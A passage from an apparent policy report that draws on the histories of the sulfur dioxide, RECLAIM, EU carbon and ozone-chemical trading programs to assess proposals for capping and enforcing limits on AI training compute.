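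The court's first objection concerned where the cuts would happen. EPA had calculated the cheapest way to reduce emissions across the whole region and let plants trade between states, but the statute requires each state to stop its own harmful contribution. Under the rule, power plants in Alabama could in theory have bought enough allowances to cover all their existing emissions, without reducing their effect on the air in Davidson County, North Carolina. EPA's models predicted that Alabama's plants would make cuts, but the judges replied that the rule did not require them to. North Carolina had not argued that all trading was illegal, and the court did not say that it was.

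The second part concerns EPA's plan to make plants surrender extra allowances so that a surplus would not flood the Title IV market. The utilities said EPA had no authority to do this, and the judges agreed that "no statute confers authority on EPA to terminate or limit Title IV allowances". As the first section explained, the law says that nothing limits the power of the United States to end or restrict allowances. Both sides accepted that this provision gave EPA no power of its own, so the court didn't decide what it meant.

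The judges also objected to the size of the cuts. EPA had set each state's limit as a percentage of its Title IV allowances, which Congress had based on fuel use in 1985 to 1987 to deal with acid rain. EPA had not explained how those numbers related to fine particles in 2015. It had said it chose them partly to preserve the sulfur market, which gave its opponents one of their better arguments. The judges thought preserving the market might be a valid goal but could not find that goal in the provision EPA was using.

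On the day of the ruling, the allowance price fell from $315 to $115. The ruling removed the prospect of a tighter limit, which had kept the price up, but did not add any allowances or change what one could be used for that year. In December, according to ELR's *North Carolina v. EPA* (2008), the same court let the rule stay in force until EPA replaced it, because cancelling it at once would have left the air dirtier. The price kept falling anyway, since any replacement would have to restrict trading between states.

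If Title IV had let EPA lower the cap, the agency could have issued fewer allowances and would not have needed the provision about upwind states. The utilities' objection would have had no basis, and North Carolina's would have had much less. Such a power might not have survived other lawsuits, and Congress might not have passed the 1990 bill with it included, because free allowances had won votes partly on the expectation that utilities would keep them. Still, the missing authority seems the most plausible single cause of the market's end.

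### State limits and worthless allowances

EPA proposed a replacement in July 2010 and finished it a year later as the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule. It gave each covered state its own limit on sulfur dioxide from power plants and allowed only limited trading between states, within two separate groups. Plants would need a new kind of allowance to comply and could not use the old ones.

A utility in a state with a tight limit now had to cut its emissions no matter how many Title IV allowances it held, and after the cuts it needed few of them. Title IV still required every plant to surrender one allowance per ton, but total emissions were far below the national cap and owners already had more allowances than they could use. The D.C. Circuit suspended and then overturned the new rule, and the Supreme Court restored it in 2014, so it took effect only in 2015. By then, the prospect of the rule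 had already destroyed demand for allowances. Evolution Markets' *Annual SO2 Allowance Auction Clears at Record Low* (2012), a broker's report, attributes the fall in price over the previous year to the rule, three years before any plant had to comply with it.

The average winning bid fell from about $390 in 2008 to $70 in 2009. Clearing prices and numbers of bidders in other years show the same decline. Each row of the table covers the 125,000 allowances that EPA offered for immediate use.

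| Auction | Clearing price | Bidders |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $126.00 | 36 |
| 2003 | $171.80 | 38 |
| 2005 | $690.00 | 31 |
| 2006 | $860.07 | 22 |
| 2007 | $433.25 | 17 |
| 2010 | $36.20 | 14 |
| 2011 | $2.00 | 9 |
| 2012 | $0.56 | 13 |
| 2014 | $0.35 | 9 |
| 2023 | $0.04 | 2 |
| 2025 | $0.01 | 1 |
| 2026 | No bids | 0 |

The bidders in EPA's 2006 auction included banks, energy traders and utilities. Morgan Stanley bought 70,000 allowances for immediate use, and the Clean Air Conservancy Charitable Trust bought two for $1,700 each. The auction, which also included 125,000 allowances usable seven years later, raised $144.8 million. The 2012 auction raised about $100,000 for the same quantity, and several winning bidders were student groups. In 2025, one bidder, listed only as "J. M.", bought all 250,000 allowances for $2,500. Nobody bid at the auction of March 31, 2026, although EPA would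 have had to accept a bid of one cent. EPA still holds the auctions because the 1990 law requires them.

Anyone who held allowances as an investment did badly. The 6.2 million allowances held at the end of 2005 were worth almost $10 billion at that month's peak price, but would have sold for $434 million at the 2009 auction price. Schmalensee and Stavins worry that this history will make companies trust future markets less. A company that expects its saved permits to become worthless has little reason to cut early.

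The market may also have become less useful. Schmalensee and Stavins note that as plants made similar cuts, their costs became more alike, which leaves less to gain from trading. According to a commentary on the website of Resources, the magazine of a Washington research institute, trading between states was very unlikely to return without new legislation, and it has not returned.

### Emissions kept falling

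Sulfur dioxide emissions kept falling after trading ended. Units in the Acid Rain Program emitted about 5.1 million tons in 2010, when an allowance cost $36. They emitted 1.5 million tons in 2016, according to EPA's *Progress Reports*, and 936,000 tons in 2021, according to EPA's *2021 Power Sector Programs* (2023).

An allowance price near zero means that other rules had replaced the national cap as the reason plants cut emissions. In 2023, 3,236 units at 1,135 plants were still under Title IV, and about half of them were also under the state limits, according to EPA's *Program Basics*. From 2015, a separate rule on mercury and other toxic metals, which did not allow trading, pushed many coal plants to install controls that also remove sulfur dioxide. Other coal plants closed because natural gas was cheap.

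The sulfur program therefore failed as a market after about a decade of normal operation, but stricter rules took over its role of limiting pollution, and the air continued to improve. Advocates of a compute market who cite the program should say whether they mean it as a precedent for keeping total computation down or for giving companies a stable price on which to plan. Replacing a compute market with tighter limits on each developer would count as a failure only for the second purpose.

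### Los Angeles: small sources and no savings

The air quality agency for greater Los Angeles began its Regional Clean Air Incentives Market, known as RECLAIM, in 1994. The larger of its two parts covered nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog. About 390 facilities took part, including refineries, power plants, cement works and many smaller factories. They emitted some 25,000 tons of nitrogen oxides in the first year, an average of about 65 tons each. A large coal unit in the sulfur program could emit 65 tons of sulfur dioxide in half a day.

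Continuous monitors in every small boiler would have cost too much, so the agency required them only on the largest equipment, which produced most of the emissions. Operators of smaller equipment metered the fuel it burned and multiplied that amount by a standard emission factor. Like EPA, the agency filled gaps in the data with substitute values unfavorable to the operator.

Two design choices left the market exposed. First, because California was in recession when the program started, the agency based each facility's credits on its output in a good year before the program. Credits therefore exceeded emissions by more than half in 1994, and the agency cut them each year until the surplus disappeared around 1999. Until then, companies could buy credits for a few thousand dollars a ton and had little reason to install pollution controls. Second, the agency made each credit expire after a year,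 so companies could not save the surplus. Officials feared that companies would use saved credits all at once and cause a bad smog season.

In the summer of 2000 California's electricity market broke down. Hydroelectric power was short, demand was high, and old gas plants around Los Angeles ran far more than usual. Their owners needed credits immediately, and there were no banked credits to use. The average credit price rose to roughly $45,000 a ton, about ten times its level the year before. Emissions that year were about 20,000 tons, which exceeded the cap of about 17,000 tons.

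The agency had no automatic fine like the one in Title IV. It deducted excess emissions from a facility's later credits and negotiated penalties case by case. One power company, AES, agreed in December 2000 to pay $17 million. In a typical year, roughly nine in ten facilities complied, well below the sulfur program's record. A fixed fine of $2,000 a ton would not have helped much when credit prices peaked, because credits cost more than twenty times as much.

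In 2001 the agency took the large power plants out of the market, ordered them to install controls and charged them $15,000 for each excess ton. Prices fell back, and the agency let the plants return in 2007. Unlike EPA, it could lower its own cap, and did so in 2005 and 2015, but this was evidently not enough to preserve the market. In 2017 it decided to phase the program out and return to command-and-control regulation, partly because a new state law required many of the same facilities to install modern controls.

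RECLAIM's reputation as a failure is a little unfair. Fowlie, Holland and Mansur (2012), in *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?*, compared its facilities with similar ones elsewhere in California that remained under ordinary rules, and found that emissions fell by about 20 percent more on average at the RECLAIM facilities. This is stronger evidence than any available for the sulfur program, because every large plant joined that program, leaving none for comparison.

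### Europe: a cap set before the data existed

The European Union opened its carbon market in January 2005 with a three-year trial phase. The market covered about 11,000 installations, including power plants, refineries, steelworks and paper mills, which together emitted about two billion tons of carbon dioxide a year. Operators mostly calculated their emissions from the fuel they burned and its carbon content, much as oil and gas units do in the sulfur program, and an independent verifier checked the result. An operator with too few allowances paid €40 for each uncovered ton and still owed the missing allowances.

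Each national government set the limits for its own industry in a plan, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, could demand changes. Hardly any government had verified figures for individual installations, so officials working to a tight schedule asked companies for their past emissions and added forecasts of growth. The companies knew that higher figures would bring them more free allowances. Governments also had a reason to be generous, because a strict plan would have put domestic firms at a disadvantage against foreign competitors.

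EU carbon allowances traded at around €30 in April 2006, when the first verified emissions for 2005 came out. Installations had emitted about 4 percent less than their allowances permitted, and the price roughly halved within days. Operators could not carry allowances from the trial phase into the next one, so the surplus had no future use, and by late 2007 an allowance cost a few cents. At that time, allowances for 2008 were trading at around €20.

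A 4 percent error was enough to wreck the EU's trial market because the cap was close to expected emissions. The sulfur program had a larger error, since smokestack monitors recorded about 7 percent more sulfur dioxide than engineers had estimated, but few people noticed because its cap was far below ordinary emissions. Suppose a group of plants would emit 100 tons without a program. If the cap is 50 and the estimate is 7 tons off, the plants still have to cut more than 40 tons, and permits stay scarce. If the cap is 98 and the plants would actually have emitted 94, nobody has to cut anything and a permit is worth nothing. The price in the EU's trial therefore depended almost entirely on forecasts that nobody had checked.

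Some of the surplus may exist because companies cut emissions in response to the high price in 2005 and early 2006. Ellerman and Buchner (2008), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, estimated that the program reduced emissions by perhaps 50 to 100 million tons a year in 2005 and 2006, or 2.5 to 5 percent. The estimate is rough because they had to guess from the same weak records what emissions would have been without the program.

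Compliance was good, and the operators who missed the first deadline held only a small share of the allowances. The trial also gave governments the verified emissions figures they had lacked at the start. The Commission used these figures to reject generous plans for 2008 to 2012, and the limit for those years was about 6.5 percent below 2005 emissions. The EU later changed its law several times to remove surplus allowances, and the market still operates. It probably recovered because the trial was short and the legislature remained willing to amend the rules.

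### Ozone-depleting chemicals: a few producers under a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to freeze and then cut the production and use of CFCs. They agreed only to a freeze for halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers. The United States carried out the treaty with tradeable allowances from 1989.

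EPA gave allowances to the companies that made or imported CFCs and halons, in proportion to their 1986 volumes, rather than trying to regulate the millions of people who owned refrigerators. Five companies made CFCs in the United States, and halon makers and importers brought the number of participants to about two dozen. EPA measured output from production records and quarterly reports, which it could check by inspecting a handful of factories, and measured imports from customs records.

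Each allowance covered one kilogram, adjusted for how much ozone the chemical destroys. A kilogram of halon 1301 counted as ten kilograms of the most common CFCs. A company could switch production between chemicals in the same group only at this exchange rate, so a trade could not increase the expected damage. When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, it required each trade to leave total production slightly lower than it would have been without the trade.

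Each kilogram above a company's allowances was a separate violation, punishable by a fine of up to $25,000, though the product sold for a few dollars a kilogram. Congress also taxed the chemicals from 1990, partly to recover the windfall producers gained from free allowances and a shrinking supply. The tax on the common CFCs began at $1.37 a pound and reached $5.35 by 1995.

The producers complied, and the United States ended ordinary CFC production at the end of 1995. The treaty had originally required only a 50 percent cut by 1998, but governments tightened it twice as evidence of ozone damage grew and substitutes appeared. US law could keep up because Title VI of the 1990 amendments required EPA to speed up the schedule if the treaty changed or new evidence called for it. Congress gave EPA no such power over sulfur dioxide in Title IV of the same act.

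Most of the cheating came from people who held no allowances. In the mid-1990s smugglers brought thousands of tons of CFCs a year into the United States, often by labeling new material as recycled, which was legal to import. Russia was still producing CFCs, and so were developing countries, which had an extra ten years under the treaty to phase them out. The tax that took away the producers' windfall also made smuggling more profitable, because smugglers didn't pay it. Federal agencies prosecuted dozens of people, and the trade declined as owners replaced old equipment.

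It is hard to say how much trading contributed. Companies traded, and the flexibility probably made it easier to close plants in a sensible order. But when limits are scheduled to fall to zero, trading can do little in the long run. The program's main advantage was that only a few factories were at the top of the supply chain. Some people would rather count AI chips than training runs for the same reason. It also helped that the biggest CFC makers, especially DuPont, were developing the replacements and expected to sell them.

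### What four cases can settle

The cases differ in almost every respect that might matter:

| | Sulfur dioxide | RECLAIM nitrogen oxides | EU carbon, 2005–2007 | US ozone chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 263 units, then about 3,200 | About 390 facilities | About 11,000 installations | About two dozen companies |
| Measurement | Smokestack monitors | Monitors at large sources, fuel meters at small ones | Fuel calculations with outside verifiers | Production and customs records |
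| Penalty | Automatic, $2,000 a ton plus the missing allowance | Negotiated, plus the missing credits | €40 a ton plus the missing allowance | Up to $25,000 a kilogram |
| Saving permits | Yes | No | Not beyond 2007 | No |
| Could regulators tighten the limit? | No | Yes | Yes, for the next phase | Yes |
| Compliance | Nearly 100% | About 90%, cap broken in 2000 | Nearly complete | High among producers, with smuggling outside |
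| Outcome | Emissions fell, market collapsed | Emissions fell, price spike, phase-out decided in 2017 | Price fell to zero, then recovered under a new cap | Production ended |

A single case can disprove a claim that some condition is necessary or sufficient. Europe's program reached high compliance with thousands of sources, so a short list of sources is helpful but not essential. The sulfur program had precise monitors, an automatic penalty and good compliance, and its market still collapsed, so these features don't guarantee that a market will last. The ozone program had no banking and no crisis on the scale of RECLAIM's, so a program can avoid such a crisis without banking.

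Four programs are too few to establish how much each of the six conditions contributed, because six conditions that are either present or absent can combine in 64 ways. RECLAIM had weaker penalties and smaller sources than the sulfur program, no banking, and an electricity crisis. Any of these could explain its worse compliance, and several probably do. The crisis seems to be the main reason for the high price in 2000, because prices fell back after the agency took the power plants out, but a bank of saved credits would likely have limited the increase. Banking seems to protect a market better against temporary shocks, such as a hot summer, than against rule changes. In the sulfur market, 6.2 million saved allowances did not stop prices from rising severalfold when EPA changed the rules.

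Two lessons hold up reasonably well across the cases. The first is to measure before setting a cap. Congress had fuel records for the sulfur plants, and EPA had the ozone companies' 1986 volumes. The European governments relied on what companies told them, RECLAIM started from a generous baseline, and both handed out too many permits. A regulator planning compute quotas should first collect a year or two of verified figures from developers, and should base the quotas on a period that ended before developers knew about the plan. The second lesson is to settle in advance who may lower the limit and by what procedure. The ozone program and the EU market both survived bad early numbers because someone had the power to lower the limit and used it.

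None of the four cases shows what happens when the regulator can't measure the capped quantity, because governments chose to cap smokestack emissions, fuel and factory output, which were already easy to count. The closest example is CFC smuggling, which bypassed the allowance system's monitoring, and for several years nobody knew how much was coming in.

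## Laws and proposals that limit training compute

No government limits the total computation that AI developers may use. Existing laws only set training compute thresholds that trigger extra duties for developers. Several writers have proposed caps, some with tradeable permits, but none has worked out the details as Congress did in Title IV.

### Thresholds in current law

| Law | Trigger | Maximum fine | Status in late 2026 |
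|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025, and fines became possible in August 2026 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties reserved for developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
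| New York's RAISE Act | The same two tests | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Illinois also uses a size test to decide which developers have duties.

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer can argue that its model doesn't, and the European Commission can put a model below the threshold in the same category. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It then has to test the model for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and to report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. California also counts computation used to improve the model after the first training run, so a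 developer can't avoid the state's 10^26 FLOP threshold by stopping that run at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and continuing with fine-tuning.

All these fines are for developers who fail to test, publish or report, not for the size of a training run, so they give no evidence about how a fine for exceeding a quota would work.

A US export rule issued in January 2025 is the closest any government has come to capping a quantity of compute. It would have limited how many advanced AI chips American companies could ship to most countries, but not what American developers used at home. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

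### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026, contains the proposal closest to the sulfur program. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, based on their size and other signs of capability, and then cap the total compute those runs could use in a given period. Developers would get tradeable permits for amounts of compute. Christoph expects the permits to be auctioned and would spend some of the money on auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them.

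The main difference from the sulfur program is that the amount of compute a permit covers would vary by developer. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, and a developer with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. If a permit covers 10^25 FLOP, a developer training a model with 10^26 FLOP would surrender ten permits with a multiplier of 1, eight with 0.8, and fifteen with 1.5. At $60 million a permit, the price in the earlier example of two developers, lowering the multiplier from 1 to 0.8 would save $120 million, so the developer would spend up to that much on the safeguards needed to lower it.

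The multiplier addresses a weakness of a plain cap, which treats reckless and careful developers alike. But it also means that the evaluators would in effect set the cap, because the number of permits would no longer fix the amount of computation. With 300 permits, developers can use 3 × 10^27 FLOP if the average multiplier is 1, and twice that if the average falls to 0.5.

The ozone program also weighted its allowances, but its weights came from chemistry and were the same for every company. An AI evaluator would be judging one company's work, with $120 million at stake. Christoph points to banking, where regulators already require more capital against riskier assets. But before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bought large amounts of mortgage securities that had low risk weights and turned out to be dangerous.

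The multiplier also has a timing problem that Christoph doesn't address. The developer needs the permits to train a model, but nobody can evaluate the model until it has been trained. The regulator would have to base the multiplier on the developer's earlier models and general safeguards, or settle the account after training. If it settled afterward, a developer could learn that it is short of permits when the model is already finished.

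Christoph suggests random audits and escalating penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion. He gives no figures for the cap, the multipliers or the fines. He concedes that "compute is not harm", that developers could split their work into pieces too small to count, and that governments could misuse the monitoring to watch private companies.

### Plan A: a cap that grows fourfold a year

In July 2026, Thomas Larsen and five colleagues published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which proposes a much larger scheme called Plan A. The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to build superhuman AI ends in disaster. The group recommends that governments adopt Plan A, but it puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

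In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the project, says the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and move existing ones into licensed data centers, where each side's inspectors can see what the other is doing. Other countries join later. Each government regulates its own companies, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the team.

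The blog commentary *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes a plan in which countries adopt cap-and-trade once AI has started to make the economy grow very fast. The countries agree to let their production of computing hardware and robots grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States is limited to 80 million robots and computing hardware equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2022. Demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. Governments auction the permits and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend.

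Congress cut sulfur emissions by about half and then kept the cap fixed, while Plan A only slows an increase. If the 2032 limits rose fourfold, the 2033 limits would be 320 million robots and 20 billion H100-equivalents. Rodriguez and Cox say the aim is to hold economic growth to one doubling a year, which would still be far faster than any large economy has grown.

The permits also cover machines, while a sulfur allowance covers one ton of emissions and can be used only once. A chip that enters service in 2032 keeps computing for years, so the cap limits how much computation is possible per second, but total FLOP keep accumulating. Like the ozone program, a cap on machines has the advantage of few producers to regulate, since only a few companies design advanced chips and only a few factories make them.

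A cap on chips does not stop one company from putting a large share of them into a single training run. Plan A addresses this with a separate ceiling on model capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. Under the sulfur cap, local air quality standards similarly limited how much pollution could build up in one area.

The plan would at first exempt consumer chips, such as those in game consoles. If production reached about twice its current level, somebody could collect enough of these chips to train a dangerous model. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes three possible responses if production looked likely to reach that level: cap ordinary consumer chips, redesign them so that they can't train AI, or cap the ordinary ones and leave redesigned ones unlimited. The last option would give manufacturers a reason to redesign their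 chips, much as the price of allowances gave utilities a reason to buy cleaner coal.

Each country's share would probably be the hardest part to negotiate. A split by population would give China about four times as much as the United States. A split by existing AI chips would favor the United States, and a split by existing factory robots would favor China. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. Congress faced a similar fight among states in 1990, but it could settle it by majority vote, and far less money was involved. One year's sulfur allowances were worth about $1.8 billion at $200 each, while 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each would be worth $16 trillion.

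The dividend may win political support as free allowances did in 1990, but the money would go to voters, most of whom no longer have jobs by the mid-2030s. AI companies would get nothing comparable and would also have to make their research public.

### Capping the use of finished models

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a cap on inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests) but not on training. The proposal is meant mainly to reduce AI's energy use and help universities and small companies compete. Preventing dangerous models is a secondary aim.

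They give three reasons for exempting training. First, a blanket cap that included development would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". Second, inference brings in most of the revenue, so capping it gives small companies with efficient systems valuable allowances to sell. Third, inference accounts for a large part of AI's emissions. They estimate that OpenAI answers 2.5 billion prompts a day at about 8 × 10^14 FLOP each, or roughly 7 × 10^26 FLOP a year, which is close to the compute needed to train one of the largest models.

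Allowances would be free, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that companies would otherwise move abroad. Each would permit a certain amount of electric power for inference, and companies could trade or bank them. A company's allocation would be

A = O × B × C

where O is the number of FLOP it has recently used, B is a benchmark for how much power a FLOP should need, and C is an adjustment that is normally 1. The regulator might set B at the level of the most efficient tenth of companies. A company that exactly meets the benchmark gets enough to continue as before. One that needs half as much power per FLOP gets twice what it needs and can sell the rest.

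Bornstein and Bedi prove that a profit-seeking company uses less computation under their permit system. Let *a* be the cost of running one FLOP, *b* the price of a permit for one FLOP, and *k* a number that describes how quickly an AI model improves with more computation. Under their assumptions, a company's best choice of FLOP is (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) without the system and (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)) with it. If *k* is 1 and a permit costs as much as the computation, use falls by 29 percent. The company's permit allocation doesn't appear in the formula, so it doesn't affect this choice, as the independence property implies.

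The proof covers only one year, though, and takes the allocation as given. Under the proposed formula, a company that uses more compute this year receives more allowances later. If it meets the benchmark exactly, each extra FLOP uses one allowance now and brings back about one over the following years, so the company loses little more than the interest. Companies would still have a strong reason to use less power per FLOP, but much less reason to use fewer FLOP. The total could grow with use, so the scheme is more like the old limit on pounds of sulfur dioxide per million BTU than the 8.95-million-ton cap.

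The exemption for training is a weakness for safety because training is the activity that creates dangerous models. A cap on inference could in principle limit how many copies of a capable model work at the same time. But Bornstein and Bedi's proposal covers only consumer use, so it wouldn't apply to the copies a developer runs for its own research.

Training is also getting harder to distinguish from inference. In reinforcement learning, a common way to improve models, a model produces many answers and the developer trains it on the good ones. Most of the computation goes into producing the answers, which is inference.

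### A fixed share of each company's compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Larsen and Dean try to avoid this problem by sorting computation by purpose. Companies would log every job on their chips, including the hours it took and the model involved, and classify it by whether it helps make models more capable. Running a model to generate training data would count, and so would running coding agents that work on better models. Serving customers would count only when the company trains on the results. An independent auditor would check the figures, and the company would publish them.

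Larsen and Dean would cap the share of its compute that a company can spend on making models more capable at 15 percent. The company in their example spends 64 percent. They estimate that a limit beginning in January 2027 would delay the start of very rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. They say a year is probably not enough to prevent a disaster, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A.

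The limit works like an emission rate, since a company that doubles its chips doubles what it may spend on new capabilities. A company that stays under its limit can't sell the unused part. The limit's simplicity has some appeal when no law exists, because one developer could adopt it and rivals could check that the developer was complying. But Dean and Larsen (2026) acknowledge in the longer website version that a determined cheat could get around the basic limit. They claim that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent.

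### Fixed limits in draft treaties

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* in 2023. Its main provision would ban any AI system trained with more than an agreed amount of compute, which is a compute threshold rather than a cap, despite the title.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a more detailed draft in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Member countries would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor smaller runs down to 10^22. They would also ban anyone from using more than 10^23 FLOP to improve an existing model. Without this limit, a developer could keep training one of today's models, many of which were already trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP.

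A limit of 10^24 FLOP is about a thousandth of the compute needed to train the largest models. At the sustained rate of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip used in the earlier examples, about 116 chips could reach it in 100 days, while reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take about 11,600. Enforcing the treaty would therefore require monitoring many universities and medium-sized companies, whereas a cap on frontier developers would involve only a handful of firms.

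Neither draft includes quotas or trading. Trading would lower the cost of meeting a limit on total training compute, but it would defeat a limit on the size of each training run, because one buyer could combine many laboratories' quotas into a single run.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who sets the shares | How developers get permits | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph | Risk-weighted compute for high-stakes training | A regulator, with independent evaluators | Auction, then trade | Escalating penalties after random audits |
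| Plan A | Growth in computing hardware and robots | Governments, by treaty | Auction, then trade | Destruction of new data centers if the deal collapses |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Power used for inference | A governing body, by formula | Free, with trade and banking | A harsh but unspecified penalty |
| Larsen and Dean | Share of compute spent on new capabilities | The same percentage for all | No permits | Publicity, until a law exists |
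| 2025 draft treaty | Size of each training run | The treaty text | No permits | Action by member countries |

### A model trained over quota still exists

Most of these proposals include little detail on penalties for a developer that breaks the limit. An obvious option would be to copy the sulfur program's automatic penalty, which deducted allowances to cover the shortfall and added a fine. This remedy suits acid rain well because a ton emitted this year does about as much harm as a ton emitted next year.

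Suppose a developer with an annual quota of 10^26 FLOP trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and gives up its whole quota the next year. Its total over the two years is what the law allowed, so it has in effect borrowed a year's compute. But it also has a model trained with twice the compute its quota permitted, and has it a year early. It can copy that model, sell access to it and use it to help build the next one.

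If the cap grew as fast as Plan A's, a developer that exceeded its quota one year and repaid the units the next would give up very little. A developer that always receives a tenth of the cap might get 100 units this year and 400 the next. If it exceeds this year's quota by 100 units and repays them next year, it will still have 300 units left, three times this year's quota. It would have to repay 400 units to give up the same share of the cap that it took.

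If a developer cheats because no rival will sell it quota, it gains the whole profit from the model, not just the price of the permits, so the fine has to be correspondingly larger. Suppose an illegal run costs $1 billion, the model would earn $5 billion, and the regulator has a 50 percent chance of detecting the run. A fine alone would have to exceed $8 billion to make cheating unprofitable. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of revenue would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

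A ban on release would reduce the fine needed to deter violations. Suppose the regulator in the same example still has an even chance of detecting the run, but whenever it does, it blocks the model's release before the developer earns anything from it. A fine of just over $3 billion would then be enough, and if detection were certain, no fine would be needed. The developer also loses more from a ban when the model is worth more, so the regulator depends less on estimating that value. The EU AI Act provides some legal basis for such a ban, since it lets the Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

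The ban would also have to cover the developer's own use of the model, because a company that couldn't sell it could still use it to write code and run experiments, and could train a smaller, legal model on its answers. A ban on internal use would be hard to enforce without seeing inside the company's data centers.

Deletion goes further, and the US Federal Trade Commission has already required it in a few privacy cases. In 2021, it made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures. But a trained model is a set of files, and a regulator can more easily confirm that a company deleted one copy than that no other copies exist. If the developer has published the files or a thief has taken them, deleting the developer's copy does not stop others from using the model.

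Stopping the run before it finishes avoids most of these difficulties. Twenty thousand chips at 10^15 FLOP per second take about 58 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a yearly reconciliation like EPA's could find the violation ten months after the run ended. A regulator that received monthly or weekly readings could order a halt when a developer reached its quota. Compute is easier to regulate than sulfur dioxide in this respect, because shutting down a power plant that ran out of allowances in December could leave people without electricity, while pausing a training run mainly inconveniences its owner.

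One scheme that Bornstein and Bedi review requires a company to pay a deposit before training and returns it, with interest, if its model causes no safety problems for a set period. A regulator could also require a similar deposit as security for compliance with the quota. This would help with start-ups that could never pay a multibillion-dollar fine.

Harsh remedies only make sense for large violations, however. If audited figures can be wrong by 6 percent, a developer that appears to exceed its quota by 3 percent may not have exceeded it, and destroying a billion-dollar model would be a strange response. A reasonable law might require repayment with heavy interest for small overruns and reserve bans for large ones. Developers would then treat the margin as extra quota, so the regulator would need to set the cap slightly lower to compensate.

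None of this would work on a government that has decided to break a treaty. Kokotajlo worries that a long agreement would make a later race more dangerous, because the world would have ten or a hundred times as many chips by the time it collapsed. The stock of chips would be like the bank of unused allowances in the Acid Rain Program. To address this, Plan A would arrange for the United States and China to be able to destroy the data centers built under the deal if it broke down, which would return both to roughly where they started. Whether either country would do so, and whether the other would believe it, are among the most uncertain parts of the plan.

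### Objections to counting compute

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that rules shouldn't depend on a model's training compute. Training compute has become a poorer guide to what a model can do, because newer models also improve by computing for longer when they answer. Many of the risks also come from how a company behaves, including how well it protects its models from theft and how it uses unreleased ones, which a threshold on one model doesn't address. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the rules to companies, chosen by something like their yearly spending on AI research and development.

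Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had defended thresholds a year earlier, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but point out that a regulator can measure it early, even before training begins, and that outsiders can verify it. They recommend using compute as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely, and relying on tests of the models after that. California and New York have in effect combined the two views, since most duties in their laws apply only to companies above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

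A cap avoids the complaint that thresholds apply to one model at a time, because a quota applies to a company and can cover everything it does with its chips, including experiments and internal use. However, the complaint that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk becomes more serious. A threshold that catches a harmless model requires the developer to do some extra testing and paperwork, but a cap may prevent the developer from training the model. Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter, and their argument does not support using it as the only limit.

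Larsen and Dean would reply that any rule that slows AI development has to reduce an input, such as computation or researchers' labor, or make developers use inputs less efficiently. Whichever the rule targets, a company could evade it by hiding some of its chips, so a regulator needs reliable compute figures even if it decides to limit something else. This seems right, and it is a good argument for measuring compute but a weaker one for capping it.

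Others oppose any limit. Bornstein and Bedi, who favor one, list the main objections. They cite an estimate that regulation lowered US economic growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year between 1980 and 2012, and the White House's view that AI companies must be free of red tape for the United States to stay ahead of China. The growth estimate covers federal rules of every kind, so it is weak evidence of what a limit on a few companies would do. The argument about China is harder to answer, because a purely American cap would not restrict Chinese developers.

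Plan A proposes a joint agreement with China, which China might accept because a guaranteed tie is better than losing. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should limit its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese developers mostly build on American advances, so slowing American companies would slow them too. If he is right, compute limits would cause less of the leakage that Stavins feared for carbon dioxide. But this holds only while Chinese developers trail American ones, and the longer an American cap lasted, the less reason they would have to stay behind.

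## Technical evidence on how precisely training compute can be measured

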